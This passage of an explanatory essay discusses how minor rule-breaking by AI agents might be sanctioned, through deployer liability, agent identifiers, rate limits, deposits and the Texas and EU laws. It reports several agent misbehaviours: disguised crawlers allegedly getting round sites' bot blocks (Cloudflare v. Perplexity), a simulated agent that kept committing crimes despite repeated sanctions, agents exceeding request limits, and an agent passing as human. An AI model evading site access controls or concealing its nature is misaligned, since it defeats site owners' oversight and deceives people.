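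Shoppers can't make Comet identify itself, so suspending them when it doesn't would be like ticketing the owner of a private driverless car who was asleep in the back seat. Amazon would also lose customers, so it might never suspend them. Users deserve a penalty mainly when they ask for the violation, for example by telling the agent to keep opening new accounts after a site has blocked it.

The deploying company can usually correct small violations most easily, because it can slow the agent down, make it read a site's instructions or keep it off the site without retraining the model. The developer is the better target for sanctions when the same fault appears in many companies' agents, though a developer that has released its model for anyone to download may be unable to correct the copies. A site owner can't tell from a burst of requests which of the two is responsible, so the deploying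 company is the sensible default, provided the owner can identify it.

### Does a penalty affect the agent itself?

Some researchers have tried sanctioning agents directly. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents that could report each other's crimes and have the offenders sanctioned. Most sanctioned agents committed another crime, after a median of one hour of game time. An agent called Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending.

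Anchor's profile told it to create conflict, and it treated each report against it as more conflict. This suggests that an agent's instructions matter more than what happens to it after it breaks a rule. If Anchor's operator had changed the profile, the crimes might have stopped that day. However, one agent with instructions to cause trouble can't show that sanctions never work on software.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives a more general reason for doubt. Fines and prison deter people because people value money and freedom, which AI agents don't value by default. An agent can still respond to a penalty if its operator has told it to keep costs down, or if the system gives it a record of earlier penalties to read, but then the deterrent is the operator's instruction.

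*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) is a little more hopeful. Its model is the case of Cephu, a hunter in a Central African band who cheated during a shared hunt. The other members, including those of the lowest status, shamed him until he rejoined the group. Under the proposal, an agent that sees another break a rule reports the breach. Once somebody has verified it, the agents that deal with the offender limit what it may do, in proportion to the breach, and lift the limits after it makes amends. The paper concedes that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes an agent's later conduct, so it proposes tying each agent to a registered legal person, who would feel the effect of the limits even if the agent did not.

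*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that many agents edit together, borrows Ostrom's graduated sanctions to deter attentive operators and to contain the agents of inattentive ones. An agent that ignores a warning is restricted to a few edits an hour, which limits the damage even if it learns nothing. It then loses privileges and is finally banned. The design doesn't keep a persistently faulty agent in quarantine forever, because people would have to keep reviewing it.

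### Giving agents a number plate

Alan Chan, a researcher on AI governance, has worked with co-authors on how to connect an agent to somebody responsible for it. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) considers identifiers that would show which agent took an action, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of a system, such as one user's shopping session. The identifier could come with information such as who developed the system and what incidents it has been involved in.

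*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and another group, adds "identity binding", which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible. It compares the tools agents need to those that already make the internet usable, such as the system browsers use to check that a shop's website is genuine.

Suppose a hotel site receives 5,000 requests in ten minutes. An ordinary identifier would show that they all came from one agent, so the site could slow that agent down without blocking other visitors. With identity binding, the site could also complain to the company behind the agent. If the company kept activity logs, it could check whether a customer had asked for 5,000 pages or the software had got stuck in a loop.

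Since 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has cryptographically signed its web requests, and a site can check the signature against a public key that OpenAI publishes. Another program can easily copy the agent's user-agent string, but it can't produce the signature without OpenAI's private key.

A signature that identifies the company doesn't identify the customer, and most sites don't need to know who the customer is. If every agent gave its user's name, websites could track people far more easily than they can now. The company could keep the name and reveal it only when the law requires, much as a number plate doesn't show passing drivers who owns the car.

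Operators also need a reason to join. Perplexity declined to identify its assistant because it expected Amazon to block the assistant. If sites turn away every agent that identifies itself, identifiers will mostly serve to exclude honest agents. A site that wants agents to identify themselves should offer them something in return, such as a higher request limit than anonymous traffic gets.

### Starting again under a new name

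Escalating sanctions fail if an operator can escape a bad record by opening a new account. A company can create a new agent identity in minutes, whereas it can't easily replace 4,000 registered cars.

Suppose a price-comparison service earns an extra $40 a day by exceeding a site's request limit. The site notices after five days and bans the account, and a new account costs $10. The service earns $200 and pays $10 every five days, or $38 a day after costs. If the site warns it first and bans it only on the tenth day, it earns $39 a day. The ban barely reduces the service's profit in either case, because the service never reaches a level of the pyramid where the penalty exceeds the gain.

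The economist Eric Friedman and the computer scientist Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). If people can change names freely, others have to treat every newcomer with some distrust, so that starting again puts a person at a disadvantage. In the example, the site could give new accounts such a low limit for 30 days that the service earns nothing extra. The service would then have to wait a month after each ban, and would make $190 every 35 days, or about $5 a day.

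Honest newcomers also have to wait out the month. A refundable deposit would be quicker. If the service forfeited a $500 deposit with every ban, it would end up $310 worse off each time it tried the trick. But a student or a small charity may not have $500 to spare, and a site that keeps forfeited deposits has a reason to ban people.

Binding each agent to a legal person is the better solution where it's practical, since the sanctions then follow the company to its next agent. But a determined operator can set up another company, use a stolen identity or register somewhere with lax checks. Stock exchanges limit this by vetting firms before they trade. Similar vetting would be too burdensome for everyone who asks an agent to book a table. Stricter checks could apply only to companies that run agents on a large scale, while small operators would be subject to the newcomer limits.

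### What a website can do

Websites can respond much faster than a regulator, and they have several levels to choose from.

A site can begin with a warning that software can process. The standard response to too many requests is error 429, which can include the number of seconds to wait. A well-designed agent then slows down without human involvement. If it doesn't, the site can limit its speed, then block it from certain pages or the whole site. If the agent uses a customer's account, the site can suspend that account, preferably for a short time, before closing it.

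Speed limits are the most useful of these for small violations. They reduce the harm immediately, they delay innocent users only slightly, and the site can lift them automatically once traffic returns to normal. Blocking is more likely to provoke attempts to get around it, as Amazon found when its block lasted less than a day.

A company that serves many sites has more power to sanction a crawler than a single site does. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused Perplexity of using disguised crawlers to access sites that had disallowed its declared ones. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed and prohibited all bots from accessing them. When it asked Perplexity about the sites, it got detailed answers. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised crawlers for its customers. Perplexity disputed the findings and said Cloudflare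 had confused its traffic with another company's.

No independent party settled that dispute before the penalty took effect. Cloudflare may well have been right, but it also sells services that control and charge bots. Amazon has commercial reasons to dislike Comet too. In the letter, Kaba complained about security, but also that the assistant doesn't offer customers the option to add items to an existing delivery. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest product won't look at the advertisements. The appeals court judge, Milan Smith, thought that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

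Private enforcement can also harm people who do useful work against a site's wishes. The ACLU and Knight First Amendment Institute's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) supported Perplexity in the appeal. Such groups have long worried that broad hacking laws threaten journalists and researchers who collect data from websites, for example to test whether a site discriminates.

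Law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on the ruling alongside McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, sees a dilemma. Websites need to be able to fend off hostile traffic, but they will claim too much control if the law backs whatever they ask for. Ordinary people also can't check every site's terms before visiting.

An appeal would reduce the risk and still let a site act. The Texas Stock Exchange's plan is a good model, since a firm learns exactly which rule it broke and has three weeks to dispute the fine. An explanatory error message is enough for a speed limit that ends after an hour. Someone who loses an account with years of purchases or business records should see the evidence and get a decision from a person who wasn't involved in the suspension.

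The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to do much of this, including giving reasons and offering a complaints procedure. But it mainly covers restrictions that a platform imposes because of what a user posted, so it might not cover a shopper who lost an account for using an agent.

### What public law reaches

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has the most explicit correction period of any American AI statute. Before suing, the attorney general must notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the violation. If the company fixes it in that time, explains in writing how it did so, and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general can't seek a penalty.

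If the company doesn't fix the fault after hearing about it, a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't. A continuing violation can cost $2,000 to $40,000 a day. This is quite close to what suits software, because the penalty depends on how the company responds once it knows about the fault.

However, the law covers almost none of the violations in this section. It forbids developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawfully discriminating against people. An agent that exceeds a website's request limit doesn't break these rules, so its operator doesn't get the notice or the 60-day period.

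Other states have used similar ideas. Utah's 2024 AI law gives companies that test a product under an agreement with the state time to correct violations before they pay a penalty. Colorado's AI Act, as legislators passed it in 2024, gave a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation themselves while following a recognised risk management framework. The act was aimed at AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job.

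The EU's AI Act sets large maximum fines and lets officials adjust the amount. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for prohibited practices, and up to €15 million or 3 percent for breaching most other duties. For small companies the lower of the two figures applies, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would face at most €300,000 for a breach in the second category.

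When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, whether it was intentional, whether the company reported it, and how well the company cooperated and limited the harm. National penalties can also include warnings. Most of this fits Ayres and Braithwaite's model, although the Act doesn't tell authorities to start with a warning. The rules on national penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

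Two parts of the Act come close to covering minor violations by agents. Since August 2026, providers must design systems that deal directly with people to let them know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. An agent that phones a restaurant and lets the staff think it is human could therefore put its provider in breach. Developers of general-purpose models also need a policy for complying with copyright law. The EU's code of practice, which they can sign to help show compliance, commits them to using crawlers that obey robots.txt. This commitment applies to collecting training material, not to an agent opening a page at its user's request.

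| Law | Chance to correct | Does it reach a small violation by an agent? |
|---|---|---|
| US exchange rules | Grouping of violations once the firm corrects the cause, at some exchanges | Yes, through the registered firm |
| Texas AI law | 60 days after notice | Hardly ever, because it targets harmful purposes |
| EU AI Act | No fixed period, but correction can reduce the fine | Sometimes, for undisclosed AI or training crawlers |
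| US hacking law | None | Rarely, and not Perplexity's assistant on the facts before the Ninth Circuit |
| A site's terms of service | Whatever the site allows | Yes, mainly through the user's account |

The hacking law is poorly suited to small violations because a company that sues under it must show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Amazon met that threshold at the district court, but the owner of a small website whose server slowed down for ten minutes would struggle to meet it.

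Even regulators with power over an agent's operator may be lenient about a first offence. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that this happens even under rules that seem absolute. Regulators publish guidance on how to comply, and a company that followed it will often only have to correct the problem for the future. Because regulators mainly ask for good governance, which can reduce the risk of violations but never remove it, they find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure. The paper suggests that, in practice, the company owes something like due diligence.

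That is a reasonable way to treat one burst of requests. It would be too lenient for the tenth burst from the same fault, because a good governance system wouldn't keep missing a known problem. A regulator has to see the earlier nine bursts to tell these cases apart, and *Regulating AI Agents* questions whether public authorities have the capacity to monitor what agents do. Websites hold most of the records, and each site's records cover only its own visitors. An agent that exceeds the limit once on each of a thousand sites would look like a first offender on all of them.
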